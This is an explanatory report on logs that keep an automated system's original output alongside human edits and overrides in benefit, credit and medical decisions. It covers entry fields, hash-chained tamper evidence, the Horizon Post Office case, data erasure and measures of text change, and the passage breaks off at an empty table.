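# Logs of Model Output and Human Edits in Automated Decisions

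## What is a change-tracking log, and what does one entry contain?

A change-tracking log is a record of decisions that people make with the help of a computer model. For each case, it records what the model produced, the decision that took effect, and who made each change and when. Agencies and companies use such models to decide benefit claims, bail, child protection referrals, medical treatment and insurance payouts, and to write police reports. The model supplies a score, a recommendation or a draft, and an official, doctor or judge decides what to do with it. The finished decision usually goes out under that person's name. If nobody kept the model's version, a claimant who complains about a mistake cannot find out whether the model or the official made it.

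The model output is what the system produced before any person changed it, and the final decision is the version that took effect, changed or not. The decision-maker is the person who receives the output. They can accept it unchanged, edit it by changing its wording or details but not its conclusion, or override it by replacing the conclusion with a different one. For example, a doctor edits a machine-written discharge summary by correcting a date, and overrides it by striking out "no follow-up needed" and ordering a scan. Some changes fall between an edit and an override, such as softening "must return in a week" to "should return in a week", so the log's designer has to decide in advance how to count them.

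Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, is a large part of why people want these logs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when something looks wrong, and warns that overseers can miss inaccurate outputs and introduce errors of their own. A reviewer may therefore accept an output after reading it carefully or without reading it at all, and may override a right answer with a wrong one. Recording only that the reviewer accepted or overrode the output doesn't show which of these happened.

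### Records that look similar

Most organisations already keep logs of some kind, but a system log or an access log cannot serve as a change-tracking log because neither contains the decision. A system log records that the software ran, for example that a request arrived at 09:14, the model answered two seconds later, and no error occurred. An access log lists who opened a file and when.

A document's version history comes closer because it preserves earlier text, but it normally attributes that text to whoever saved it. If an official pastes a machine's draft into a word processor, the history lists the official as the author of every sentence and doesn't mark which words came from the machine. Later corrections then look like a writer revising their own work.

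Software engineers have a more powerful form of version history for code and settings, but it has a related weakness. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, point out that such tools mostly serve developers and often omit who approved a change and why. They propose an audit trail, which is broader than a change-tracking log because it follows a model from its training data through testing and release to later incidents, and records approvals along the way. One of their hypothetical scenarios shows where the narrower log fits in. An assistant called NoteAssist drafts visit summaries, which clinicians accept, edit or overwrite. Some months later, a hospital's safety office notices delayed follow-up of abnormal test results. Among other things, the office needs to know how often clinicians accepted the drafts with minimal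 edits, which a list of who opened which chart would not show.

### One entry, field by field

In this invented example, a person claims a disability benefit. The agency's model scores each claim between 0 and 1 and recommends refusal at 0.60 or above. This claim scores 0.71, so the system drafts a refusal letter. An official reads the file, changes the outcome to an award and edits the letter to match.

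| Field | Content of the entry |
|---|---|
| Case number | DB-20417 |
| Input snapshot | Claim form, family doctor's report and benefit history, as they stood at 09:14 on 12 March 2026 |
| Model version | Claims model 3.2; letter template 8; refusal recommended at 0.60 or above |
| Original output | Score of 0.71 for refusal; recommendation to refuse; full text of the draft refusal letter |
| What the screen displayed | A red banner reading "Refusal recommended", with the draft letter below it; no score |
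| Final version | Award; full text of the letter as sent, with the claimant's misspelt surname corrected |
| Person | Official 218, authorised to decide disability claims |
| Times | Output produced 09:14; case opened 14:02; decision confirmed 14:13 |
| Reason | "Physiotherapist's letter, scanned 11:30 today, says claimant cannot walk more than 20 metres. Model did not have it." |

The change of outcome makes this an override. Correcting the surname would have been an edit if the official had done nothing else.

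Some of these fields are most useful when someone disputes a decision. By June the claimant's file will also contain the physiotherapist's letter, and a reviewer who opens the file then could easily conclude that the model had ignored strong evidence. The input snapshot shows that the letter was not there at 09:14. The model version matters for a similar reason, since the agency may well have replaced the model or moved the cut-off before anyone complains.

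A designer would probably leave out the screen display before any other field. In this case the official saw a red banner instead of the score of 0.71. The banner pushed them towards refusal more strongly than a middling score would have, and a reviewer who had only the original output would underestimate that pressure.

The times show that the official had the case open for at most eleven minutes before confirming, but not what the official did in that time. The stated reason is the official's own account. Ojewale and colleagues note that audit trails in general establish the order of events without showing that one event caused another, and the same caution applies here. The scan time at least supports the official's account, because the letter reached the file after the model had run.

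Ojewale and colleagues propose a core format for every event in their trail. It includes an event number, a timestamp, the system, the actor, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and integrity data that make tampering detectable. Everything else goes into a general field called "details", so an agency that adopted the format would have to specify for itself that "details" must hold both versions of the decision and the screen display. When their demonstration software monitors a model in use, it records digital fingerprints of the request and the response, plus an optional short preview. This is a sensible way to protect private data, but a lost text can't be recovered from its fingerprint, which can only confirm that a surviving text is the original. The full draft therefore has to be stored somewhere else, under tighter access.

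### Scores, drafts and pending actions

The benefit claim combines a score with a draft letter. Many systems produce only one of these, and the entry changes accordingly.

When a model gives a score, the decision-maker usually chooses an outcome rather than entering a different number. Comparing that outcome with the score requires knowing the cut-off. A score of 0.71 amounts to a recommendation to refuse if the cut-off is 0.60, but to award if it is 0.75. The score does not necessarily mean a 71 percent chance of anything. The FDIC (2024), the US agency that insures bank deposits, explains in its manual for credit card examiners that most credit scores only rank applicants against one another, and that turning a score into a probability takes a further step, calibration.

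People can also override a score by changing the model's inputs. Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017), a section of the European Banking Authority's guidelines, distinguishes overrides of a rating model's inputs from overrides of its outputs. Suppose the benefits official had typed the physiotherapist's finding into the claim form and run the model again. The score might have fallen to 0.38, and the official could have accepted the new recommendation. A log that kept only the last run would record this as an acceptance, even though the official's edit had changed the result.

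For a draft text, the entry needs both the model's draft and the official's edited version in full. If the software saves over the draft as the official types, the original is lost within seconds, so the system must copy the draft before it opens the editor. An official may also ask the model for a second attempt. The log should keep every attempt, because keeping only the last would omit a discarded first draft that reached the opposite conclusion.

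An AI agent takes actions itself, such as sending letters or changing payments, and an organisation may require it to stop and wait for approval first. In a variant of the invented claim, the agent proposes to close the case, stop an interim payment and post the refusal letter. The original output is then the exact set of commands, with the records and amounts they affect. The entry also needs the result of running them, because a payment change that an official approved may still fail or run twice. The screen display matters even more than it did for the letter, because if the approval box reads "Close case DB-20417?" and leaves out the interim payment, the official has approved less than the agent will do.

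Acceptance, edit and override do not quite cover escalation. Gaube and colleagues include escalating a decision, along with halting a process, among the ways a person can intervene. An official who passes the agent's proposal to a supervisor has not yet decided anything, so the entry has to stay open until the supervisor acts, and it will then name both the official and the supervisor.

### Where the practice comes from

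The idea of correcting a record without destroying the earlier version is much older than current AI, and in laboratories it began with records written in ink. A US rule on nonclinical laboratory studies, which CustomsMobile reproduces with a source note of December 1978, requires that a change to an entry leave the original legible, and that whoever makes the change give a reason, a date and a signature or other identification. The rule's current wording also covers automated data collection, and it requires most of what a change-tracking log contains. When a person changes an entry that a machine made, the original must remain visible, and the record must include the reason, the date and the name of the person responsible.

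The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued 21 CFR Part 11, a general rule on electronic records, in March 1997. The current text of *Controls for closed systems* in the eCFR requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the date and time of every operator action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. It also requires that record changes "not obscure previously recorded information." Limits on access and revision control for the system's own documentation are separate requirements. A drug company could not satisfy the audit-trail clause by showing who had logged in.

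Unlike the laboratory rule, the audit-trail clause does not require a reason. In *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003), the FDA said that it did not intend to enforce the audit-trail requirement while it re-examined Part 11, after companies complained that the rule was costly and discouraged innovation. Part 11 stayed in effect, as did the underlying record-keeping rules, including the one for laboratories.

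Banks developed a similar practice because they wanted to know whether their staff should be overruling credit scores. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explained how to track these overrides in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997). It sorted them by reason. A policy override follows a special rule the bank has made for certain kinds of application. An informational override is based on something the model lacked, such as the invented official's physiotherapy letter. An intuitive override is based on "gut feeling". The OCC wanted a special report of all overrides by reason, partly to check compliance with bank policy and partly to see how the loans turned out.

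It also defined how to calculate override rates for scores where higher means safer. The high-side override rate is the share of applicants above the cut-off whom staff refused. The low-side rate is the share of applicants below the cut-off whom staff approved. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and staff refuse 30 of the 600 who score above the cut-off and approve 60 of the 400 who score below it. The high-side rate is 5 percent and the low-side rate is 15 percent. Dividing all 90 overrides by all 1,000 applicants gives 9 percent, which hides the fact that staff approved low-scoring applicants at three times the rate at which they refused high-scoring ones.

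Banks could make their override statistics look better by choosing what to count. Some sent applicants with scores in a certain range, such as 190 to 210, to an analyst and left all of them out of the statistics. The OCC called this inappropriate and recommended measuring overrides against the upper score, which is 210 in this example.

Bank supervisors were wary of overrides. The FDIC manual, in a chapter dated March 2007, compares a high volume of overrides to having no cut-off score at all, and tells examiners to verify that managers review override reports and track performance. Gaube and colleagues treat the ability to intervene as a protection against the model's errors, but for a bank examiner, frequent intervention could itself be the problem, because it let unmeasured judgement back into a process that the bank had tested statistically. Supervisors also worried about discrimination.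 OCC examiners could compare applicants whom staff had approved by override with applicants from a protected group who had scored about as well and been turned down, but they needed a record of both the score and the outcome to do so.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the earlier OCC guidance on April 17, 2026, along with later guidance on models. Three US banking agencies jointly issued the replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which sets no enforceable standards. It discusses adjustments to model output and the tracking of exceptions, but does not use the word "override". It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so each bank decides through its own risk management which controls apply to machine-written letters and to actions awaiting approval.

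## How does a system record who changed what, and keep the record from being altered?

No system could fill in all nine fields of the entry for claim DB-20417 at 14:13, when the official confirms the award. By then, the official has typed over the draft letter and someone has scanned the physiotherapist's letter into the file. The system has to save each item while it still exists, which mostly means doing the steps in the right order.

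### Recording the decision as it happens

At 09:14 the software should write the score, the recommendation and the draft letter to storage before it sends anything to a screen. Otherwise a crash could destroy the original before the official starts editing. Axon built Draft One, its program for drafting police reports, without this step.

The system should record the model version and the inputs in the same write. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), which proposes a ledger of how the public's contributions shape AI systems, calls for strict versioning of models and datasets so that references stay clear as systems change. The cut-off of 0.60 needs its own version number because the agency can change it without changing the model. For the inputs, the system can either copy the claim form and the doctor's report or record a digital fingerprint of each and leave the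 documents in the case file. Fingerprints take up much less space, but the agency must then keep the documents.

When the official opens the case at 14:02, the system has to connect the session to a person. A username isn't enough, because several people may be using the same account. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, recommend that staff sign in through their employer's identity service. The software then ties a cryptographic key to the session and uses it to sign each of their actions. For sensitive actions, the system can require the person to prove their identity again. An agency might reasonably want this for stopping a payment, but probably not for correcting a surname.

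While the official works, the system adds an entry for each change and never overwrites an earlier one. If the official switches the outcome to an award, back to a refusal and then to an award again, the log should contain all three changes, even though the last two cancel out. CHAP stores changes in JSON Patch, a standard format that lists operations such as "replace" or "add" and where in the document each applies. A program can replay these operations in order to reproduce the final text.

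The final version in the log has to be the letter that the claimant receives. This may differ from the text the official confirmed, because many systems add a letterhead, standard paragraphs and appeal instructions afterwards. If the log copies the text before then, it will omit these additions and any errors in them, such as a wrong appeal deadline.

Finally, the system should write the log entry in the same step as the decision. Databases can bundle two writes so that both succeed or both fail. Otherwise, a fault between the two writes can leave an award with no entry explaining it, or an entry for an award that never took effect. Shahid and colleagues treat this as the crucial property of their design, in which every change of state has an entry and rejected changes have none.

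Engineers also have to decide when an entry counts as saved, which is the subject of *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026). Software that reports an entry as saved while it is still in working memory can lose it in a power cut. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for filtering what an AI assistant sees of a shared screen, keeps its log in memory and does not claim that the log would survive a crash.

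Logging need not add much delay. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, measured a median delay below 1.3 milliseconds per action in a program that logs what AI agents do on personal computers. A harder problem is that a system designed not to decide without logging must stop deciding when the log breaks down. A benefits office can tolerate that for an afternoon, but a hospital ward probably needs a fallback, such as a local queue that the system copies into the main log later. Staff should mark those entries as late.

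### Linking the entries in a hash chain

These steps produce a good record at the time, but they don't prevent someone from changing it in June, when the claimant complains about something else in the file.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function a change of one character gives a completely different one. A hash chain uses this to tie each entry to the one before it. *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks AI agents' actions against signed permissions, uses essentially this formula:

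h(i) = H(h(i−1) joined to entry i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the fingerprint of entry i, and h(i−1) is the fingerprint of the entry before it. The calculation of each fingerprint uses the previous one, so each fingerprint depends on every earlier entry in the log.

Real systems generally use the function SHA-256, which is impractical to compute by hand. For the benefit claim, we use a toy function that joins the two numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 787. To keep the numbers short, we use only the time from each entry and start the chain from 000.

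| Entry | Joined number | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model recommends refusal, 09:14 | 000 and 0914 | 127 |
| 2. Official 218 opens the case, 14:02 | 127 and 1402 | 397 |
| 3. Official 218 confirms the award, 14:13 | 397 and 1413 | 211 |

Suppose a manager later wants the official's review to look more thorough, and changes the opening time in entry 2 from 14:02 to 13:32. The review now appears to have taken 41 minutes instead of 11. A checker who recalculates the chain joins 127 and 1332 and gets 327, but the fingerprint recorded in entry 2 is still 397, so the checker can tell that something was altered.

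The manager could replace 397 with 327, but entry 3 would reveal the change. Its fingerprint of 211 was calculated from 397, and recalculating it from 327 gives 641. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising AI agents' actions from a separate machine, stores in each row both that row's fingerprint and the previous row's. Its checking program works through the chain from the beginning and reports the first break it finds, identifying it as a gap in the numbering, a row that does not match its own fingerprint, or a row that points to the wrong predecessor.

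The toy function is far too weak for real use. If the manager had written 06:15 instead of 13:32, the remainder would still have been 397, and the checker would have missed the change. With only 787 possible fingerprints, it is easy to find two inputs that produce the same one. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible fingerprints, and Zhang's guarantees depend on the assumption that nobody can find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

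Real systems also include the whole entry in the fingerprint calculation, with the reason and the person's identity, and must first put it into a standard form. Otherwise a database upgrade that only reordered the fields would change every fingerprint and set off false alarms.

### Why the chain needs help from outside

If the manager controls the whole database, they can change entry 2 and then recalculate every fingerprint after it, which gives 127, 327 and 641. The new chain is consistent. *aiAuthZ* states that such a rewrite can be detected only if someone has kept an earlier fingerprint elsewhere.

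Deleting entries from the end of the log is easier still. If the manager deletes entry 3, the remaining fingerprints, 127 and 397, are still correct, and the log now reads as if the official opened the case but never decided it. The checking function in *PerceptFence* accepts a log with its end missing, and even an empty log, and its documentation states this limitation.

Digital signatures make rewriting harder. If official 218's computer signs the entries with a key that only the official can use, the manager cannot produce a valid signature for the altered time. Under CHAP's signature option, the people and agents who act sign for their own actions, so whoever runs the log cannot invent actions for them. This only works if administrators cannot get the keys. A signature also does not stop anyone from deleting the signed entry, and it permanently links a named employee to the work. *Traceable,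 Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* warns that signing can create privacy and coercion risks, and it allows people to sign under a pseudonym or have an office sign for them.

A copy of the fingerprint 211 held by someone else would expose the manager's change. If the agency had sent it to an ombudsman that evening, neither the rewritten chain ending in 641 nor the shortened chain ending in 397 would match it. The ombudsman would need only the fingerprint, not access to the claim. The agency could also send the copy to an independent timestamping service, a public log, or storage that its own administrators cannot overwrite. *Mandato* timestamps its checkpoints and aims eventually to use the "qualified" timestamps defined in EU law, which would give the checkpoints a legal presumption of integrity.

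A fingerprint protects log entries only after it has been deposited. If an agency deposits one every midnight, the day's entries can be altered without detection until then. If the manager rewrites entry 2 at five in the afternoon, the witness will receive and keep the fingerprint of the altered log.

A Merkle tree reduces the data needed for the outside check. To show that entry 2 belongs to a chain, the agency also has to supply the later links, and there could be thousands. In a Merkle tree, the software fingerprints every entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats the process until one fingerprint remains, called the root. To prove that an entry is in the tree, the agency supplies the neighbouring fingerprint at each level, and the checker recalculates the path up to the root.

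For 10,000 entries the tree has 14 levels, because 2 to the power of 14 is 16,384. Each SHA-256 fingerprint takes 32 bytes, so the proof needs 14 times 32, or 448 bytes, the size Zhang reports. With this proof, a claimant's representative could check that the entry on their client's case was in the log the ombudsman witnessed, without seeing anyone else's claim. A second kind of proof shows that yesterday's log forms the beginning of today's, and it fails if anyone has rewritten or removed yesterday's entries. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates websites use to prove their identity, uses the same structure.

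A tree still needs a witness. Zhang admits that anyone with full administrator control of the computer can stop the logging program, edit the stored data and build a new tree. A dishonest operator could also keep two trees and show one root to the ombudsman and another to the claimant. Each tree would look sound on its own, and the ombudsman and claimant would discover the deception only by comparing roots.

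*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator runs the log itself, outsiders still have to trust the operator. It proposes storing fingerprints in a blockchain, a shared database that many parties copy and check. An agency doesn't need a blockchain, though. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* considers it sufficient to keep a signed internal log and periodically make deposits at an outside service, and that seems the more sensible choice for benefit decisions.

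Even with a reliable witness, the fingerprints prove only that the data existed by a certain time and have not changed since. They don't prove that the data were true or the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash chains, Merkle trees and blockchain deposits, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

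### The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol

CHAP is the most detailed attempt so far to specify what a log of human changes to AI output should contain. Brightbeam AI, the company Shahid, Suttie and Black work for, published it in June 2026 as a working draft, version 0.2. The three argue that existing standards cover how agents access tools and communicate with one another, but that a person's correction of an agent's work usually ends up in a chat thread or a ticket comment, if it is recorded at all.

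In CHAP, a program called the coordinator receives every message from the people and agents in a shared workspace. It checks that the sender belongs there and has the authority for the action, and then carries out the change and adds a log entry together. When a reviewer changes an agent's draft, the resulting override record contains:

- the fingerprint of the draft that the reviewer started from
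- the diff, meaning the list of changes
- the complete text that results
- the reviewer's identity, the time and the reason for the change
- tags, and references to the policies that apply.

The fingerprint of the starting draft is a useful precaution because it shows which draft the corrections belong to, even if an official has two drafts of a letter open and corrects the older one. The list doesn't include what the official's screen displayed, so the benefits agency would have to add the red banner to the record itself.

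CHAP uses "override" for any change that a person makes before approving a draft, including a corrected surname. Its optional flag, "intent_preserved", is true if the reviewer kept the underlying decision and improved how the draft expressed it, and false if the reviewer substituted a different decision. In this report's terms, the first kind of change is an edit and the second is an override. The flag would be false for the change from refusal to award on claim DB-20417.

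The flag helps an organisation find out what is going wrong. Shahid and colleagues suggest that many changes marked true point to a model that makes the right decisions but explains them badly, while many marked false point to bad decisions. But the protocol lets its users decide what the flag means, and reviewers could disagree even about the example it gives. In that example, a reviewer softens the tone of a reply to a customer whose order arrived damaged and adds a sentence saying that they have requested a goodwill credit. The example marks the intent as preserved, but another reviewer could fairly say that offering to seek money for the customer is a new decision. An organisation that wants to compare its reviewers would need to write its own rule for such cases.

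The specification places some threats out of scope, including a person who approves a draft without reading it, since the record of that approval is technically perfect. It also offers no defence against an agent that invents a citation. If the network splits and two coordinators carry on separately, the log divides into two histories. Software can detect the split afterwards, but people have to decide how to repair it. An attacker who controls a coordinator could show different logs to different people unless an outside service holds the witness records.

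Organisations can also adopt CHAP without most of these protections. The lowest conformance level requires an ordered log but no override records, which belong to an optional review module. The next level adds review but not signatures or outside witnesses. A buyer told that a product "supports CHAP" should ask which modules it includes.

The specification is still a company's draft, and nobody has yet evaluated it in the field. Brightbeam has published two versions of the software, in different programming languages, and both pass the same set of tests. This shows that the specification is clear enough to build from, but not that officials will write useful reasons or that auditors can answer their questions from the resulting records. Shahid and colleagues call for pilots across several sectors and for a third version from an independent team.

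### Where changes escape the log

People have many ordinary ways of working around a recorder, usually without meaning any harm.

Copying text out of the system is probably the most common way that edits go unrecorded. An official who finds the built-in editor clumsy may paste the draft letter into a word processor, rewrite half of it and email it to the claimant. The log then shows an unchanged draft, as if the official had accepted it. An agency can reduce this by sending letters only through the recorded system and comparing each outgoing letter's fingerprint with that of the last logged version. Even then, if the official pastes a rewritten letter back in, the log shows one large replacement without the steps in between.

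Even a detailed log can't reliably show who made a change when people share an account. If four people at a busy counter use a computer that one official unlocked that morning, every change is recorded under that official's name with a valid signature. The signature makes the problem worse because the false attribution now looks like proof. A quick way to sign in, such as a card, helps more here than a stronger signature.

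An official can hide an override by regenerating a draft until the model gives the result the official wants, because generative models often give different answers to the same request. Suppose the model recommends an award in one attempt out of five on a difficult claim, and the attempts are independent. An official who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of seeing at least one award, because the chance of five refusals in a row is 0.8 to the power of 5, or about 33 percent. If the official keeps the award and the log omits the discarded attempts, the log will show that the official accepted the model's recommendation. To record every attempt, the system has to save each one on the server as the model produces it and link it to the case, even if the official closes the session.

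An official can also steer the model before there is any output to change. They might type "claimant was evasive on the phone, likely refusal" into a notes box, and the model then drafts a refusal. If the input snapshot contains the claim form and the medical report but leaves out the notes box, the refusal appears to have originated with the model. The snapshot has to include everything the model receives, even text that the official has since deleted from the screen.

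### Changes under someone else's name: the Horizon case

The best-known example of a log that identified the wrong person comes from the UK Post Office. Its accounting system, Horizon, went into branches in 2000, and the technology company Fujitsu came to run it. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster, who ran the branch under contract, responsible for the money. A group of subpostmasters sued. Horizon kept accounts and made no recommendations, so it had no model output to preserve, but the court had to settle who had made an entry, which every change-tracking log must be able to show.

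In the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, Fraser (2019) found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete branch transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. Horizon's chief architect, giving evidence for the Post Office, confirmed that an inserted transaction would look as though the subpostmaster had made it.

Fujitsu's own records did not show which entries were which. The company kept no logs of its most privileged users before 2009. From then until July 2015, the logs recorded when those users signed on and off, but not what they did. The experts for both sides agreed that even the later logs were of little use as evidence of remote access. A role that let its holder do almost anything to the data was used 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019. Staff also filled in forms for changes to data, but they completed many of them after making the change, and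 the person who raised the form was often the one supposed to monitor the work.

A hash chain on the branch accounts would not have exposed a transaction that Fujitsu inserted, because the transaction would have entered the chain with a correct fingerprint and the wrong name attached. Separate signing keys for each branch would have exposed it, as long as Fujitsu's staff could not use them. A benefits agency's log therefore has to cover the administrators and the software supplier as strictly as it covers official 218, and people outside the supplier should be able to read that part of it.

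Horizon did have a better record, a separate audit store that held the keystrokes from each branch in a form that software could write once and read many times. The trial also dealt with gaps and duplicate entries in the store, but Fraser considered it by far the best evidence available. The Post Office generally did not consult the store before deciding how to handle a discrepancy, and relied instead on management data from other systems, including one called Credence. Auditors had reported in 2011 that several Credence users, some with generic accounts, had administrator rights that let them change reports without approval.

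At the Lepton branch in October 2012, Credence attributed the reversal of a customer's £76.09 telephone bill payment to the subpostmaster. The Post Office demanded the money and the subpostmaster paid, but he denied making the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant. An engineer eventually checked the audit data, which showed that the subpostmaster had not made it. Fraser observed that if the subpostmaster had paid and not pursued the matter, the Post Office would have kept money it had no right to.

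The Post Office argued that using the audit store for every correction would be slow and expensive, and Fujitsu did charge for requests above a yearly allowance. Fraser accepted that routine corrections did not need it, but he could see no good reason for failing to check it in a serious dispute, let alone a prosecution. An agency that buys a logging system should therefore specify in the contract who can retrieve entries, how quickly and at what price.

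### Permanent records and the deletion of personal data

The protections that stop a dishonest manager from altering a log also make it hard to remove a claimant's medical details. In the EU, people can in many circumstances require an organisation to erase their personal data, and organisations must delete personal data they no longer need. How long they must keep decision records first depends on the applicable law, which a later section covers. If the full text of the physiotherapist's letter went into entry 2 of a hash chain, deleting it would break the chain from that point on.

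Systems usually keep the sensitive text out of the chain. The system stores the letter in a separate encrypted database and puts only its fingerprint in the log. To delete the letter later, the agency erases the text or destroys the key. The chain can still be verified because the fingerprint has not changed. *aiAuthZ* works roughly like this. It clears the encrypted contents of old rows, keeps the rows, and logs the clearing as a new event.

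This helps, but less than engineers sometimes hope. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed the problem in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), which treat personal data as still personal when it is encrypted or reduced to a fingerprint. The guidelines are about blockchains, and parts of them do not apply to a chain that a single organisation runs for itself, but the EDPB suggests that the protective measures could be useful there too.

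A plain fingerprint can be easy to reverse. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so anyone who holds the fingerprint of a claimant's date of birth can calculate the fingerprint of every possible date and see which one matches. The EDPB therefore recommends adding a long random value, known as a salt, or a secret key before calculating the fingerprint, and storing it separately. Once the agency has deleted both the text and the salt, nobody should be able to link the fingerprint to the person, provided that no copy of the salt has leaked and the hash function remains secure. Encryption carries the added risk that someone has copied the key or will break the method twenty years from now.

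The other fields can also be information about a person, even after the contents are erased. The entry "DB-20417, award, 12 March 2026, official 218" is information about the official, and also about a claimant if any other file connects the case number to a name. *aiAuthZ* nevertheless presents erasure and an unbroken audit history as compatible, because the contents disappear while the fact and outcome of every decision remain provable. The EDPB expects organisations to ensure that what is left cannot be linked to a person by any means reasonably likely to be used. It accepts that the entry then loses its meaning and serves only to hold the rest of the chain together.

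Correcting an error is easier than erasing one, since the agency can often add a new entry that cancels the old one. CHAP leaves the conflict with EU law on erasure to future work. The EDPB will not accept technical impossibility as an excuse, and it advises organisations that do not need a blockchain's strong guarantees to use something else. This suggests that the benefits agency should use an ordinary database with restricted access, keep salted fingerprints in the chain, and store the letters separately, encrypted with a separate key for each case. Once the agency destroys the key for DB-20417, an auditor can still confirm that nobody has tampered with the surrounding entries, but can no longer read the model's draft letter to the claimant.

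## How is the difference between the model's version and the final version measured?

Once a log holds both versions of a decision, an auditor can compare them for one disputed case or for thousands at once. This is fairly easy for a recommendation, because the official either followed it or didn't. It is much harder for a letter or a medical note, where the usual statistic, the percentage of words changed, is a poor measure of how much the changes mattered.

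### Scores and recommendations

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of model outputs shown to a decision-maker. If officials replace the model's recommendation in 36 of 500 claims, the rate is 7.2 percent. Outputs that no person reviewed don't count, so the rate depends partly on how an agency picks cases for review. An agency that sends its officials only the doubtful claims will probably have a higher rate than one that sends them all claims, even with the same model and equally careful staff.

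Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, study how to pick those cases. They use the simplest measure of change, which is 1 if the reviewer modifies the output and 0 if the reviewer confirms it, so a corrected surname counts as much as a reversed decision. They treat a confirmed output as one that was already correct. That is reasonable in their mathematical model, where the reviewer is by definition more capable than the system under review, but an agency can't assume that a tired official with eighty claims to clear is more capable than the system.

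Overrides also have a direction. When a decision has two possible outcomes, the agency can count overrides in each direction separately, as banks do with their high-side and low-side rates. For amounts of money, it needs two averages, one that lets increases and cuts cancel out and one that ignores the signs. If officials raise two weekly payments by £20 and cut two others by £20, the first average is zero, so officials are not pushing payments up or down overall. The second is £20, which is the typical distance from the model's amount when officials change a payment.

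The size of an override is harder to define when the model gives a score and the official gives only a yes or no. One option is to measure the distance between the score and the cut-off. Claim DB-20417 scored 0.71 against a cut-off of 0.60, so the official overrode the model by 0.11. Awarding a claim that scored 0.97 would be a much larger override, of 0.37, and a supervisor might want to read that case first. If the model instead assigns categories such as low, medium and high risk, an auditor can count the steps between them, but the steps may not be equal. If a court releases low-risk and medium-risk defendants and detains high-risk ones, moving someone from medium to high matters far more than moving them from low to medium.

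### Four ways to compare two texts

Suppose a model's draft contains the sentence "The claimant cannot walk 50 metres unaided", and an official changes "cannot" to "can", which alters one word in seven and reverses the meaning. A second official keeps the meaning but rewrites the sentence as "She needs help to walk fifty metres". By all four common measures, the second change is far larger than the first.

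The most basic measure is the diff, or list of changes. *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations* (Myers, 1986) describes a widely used way to compute it. The method uses a grid with the draft's words along the top and the final version's words down the side. The program must find a path from the top left corner to the bottom right. A step to the right deletes a word from the draft, and a step down inserts a word from the final version. Where the two words match, the program can move diagonally, which keeps the word and doesn't count as an edit.

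The program looks for the route with the fewest deletions and insertions. It goes as far as it can with none, then with one, then with two, until it reaches the far corner. For the first official's sentence, it moves diagonally through "The claimant" and gets stuck. A single deletion or insertion does not get it moving again. With two operations it can delete "cannot", insert "can" and move diagonally through the last four words. The number of operations, D, is

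D = N + M − 2L

where N and M are the lengths of the two texts and L is the length of the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. For the first official, D is 7 + 7 − 12, or 2. For the second, only "walk" and "metres" survive, so D is 7 + 7 − 4, or 10.

Myers's method has no operation for replacing a word, so software often reports a deletion beside an insertion as one replacement. Sometimes several sequences of deletions and insertions are equally short, and the program picks one. A diff therefore reconstructs the change and may not match what the official typed. An official who deleted the whole sentence and retyped it with "can" would produce the same diff as one who replaced only that word.

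Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, includes replacements and counts each as one change. A program works it out from the beginnings of the two texts. If d(i, j) is the distance between the first i words of the draft and the first j words of the final version, then

d(i, j) = the smallest of d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, and d(i−1, j−1) + c

where c is 0 if the two latest words match and 1 if they don't. The three options are a deletion, an insertion, and a match or replacement. The distance is 1 for the first official and 6 for the second. Programs can also count characters instead of words. The first official removed 3 characters out of 42, which is 7 percent, while the word count gives 14 percent for the same edit. *MindCopilot* (2026), a study of how people and language models write together, objects that character-level distance charges the same for correcting a fact as for a trivial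 change of letters.

Translation edit rate adds one more operation. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, wanted to measure how much editing a machine translation needs, and defined the rate as

TER = number of edits ÷ average number of words in the reference translations

Moving a block of words counts as one edit, regardless of the block's length or how far it moves. An ordinary diff would count every word in a relocated paragraph twice, once as a deletion and once as an insertion. In a log, the final version is the only reference, so the number of edits is divided by its word count. The rate is 1/7, or 14 percent, for the first official and 6/7, or 86 percent, for the second. Snover and colleagues acknowledge that the rate can overstate how much is wrong with a text. In their example, a translated news sentence gets 31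 percent, though its only real fault is a missing "American".

BLEU, another measure from machine translation, looks for runs of words that the two texts share. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, explains that it counts runs of one to four words and penalises translations that are too short. The usual formula is

BLEU = B × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

Here p1 is the share of the draft's single words that also appear in the final version, p2 is the share of its two-word runs, and so on. B is 1 unless the draft is shorter than the final version, in which case it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the final version and c is the length of the draft. Identical texts score 1. For the first official, the four shares are 6/7, 4/6, 2/5 and 1/4, which gives a BLEU of 0.49. The second official kept no two neighbouring words together, so the score is 0.

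| | "cannot" changed to "can" | Sentence reworded |
|---|---|---|
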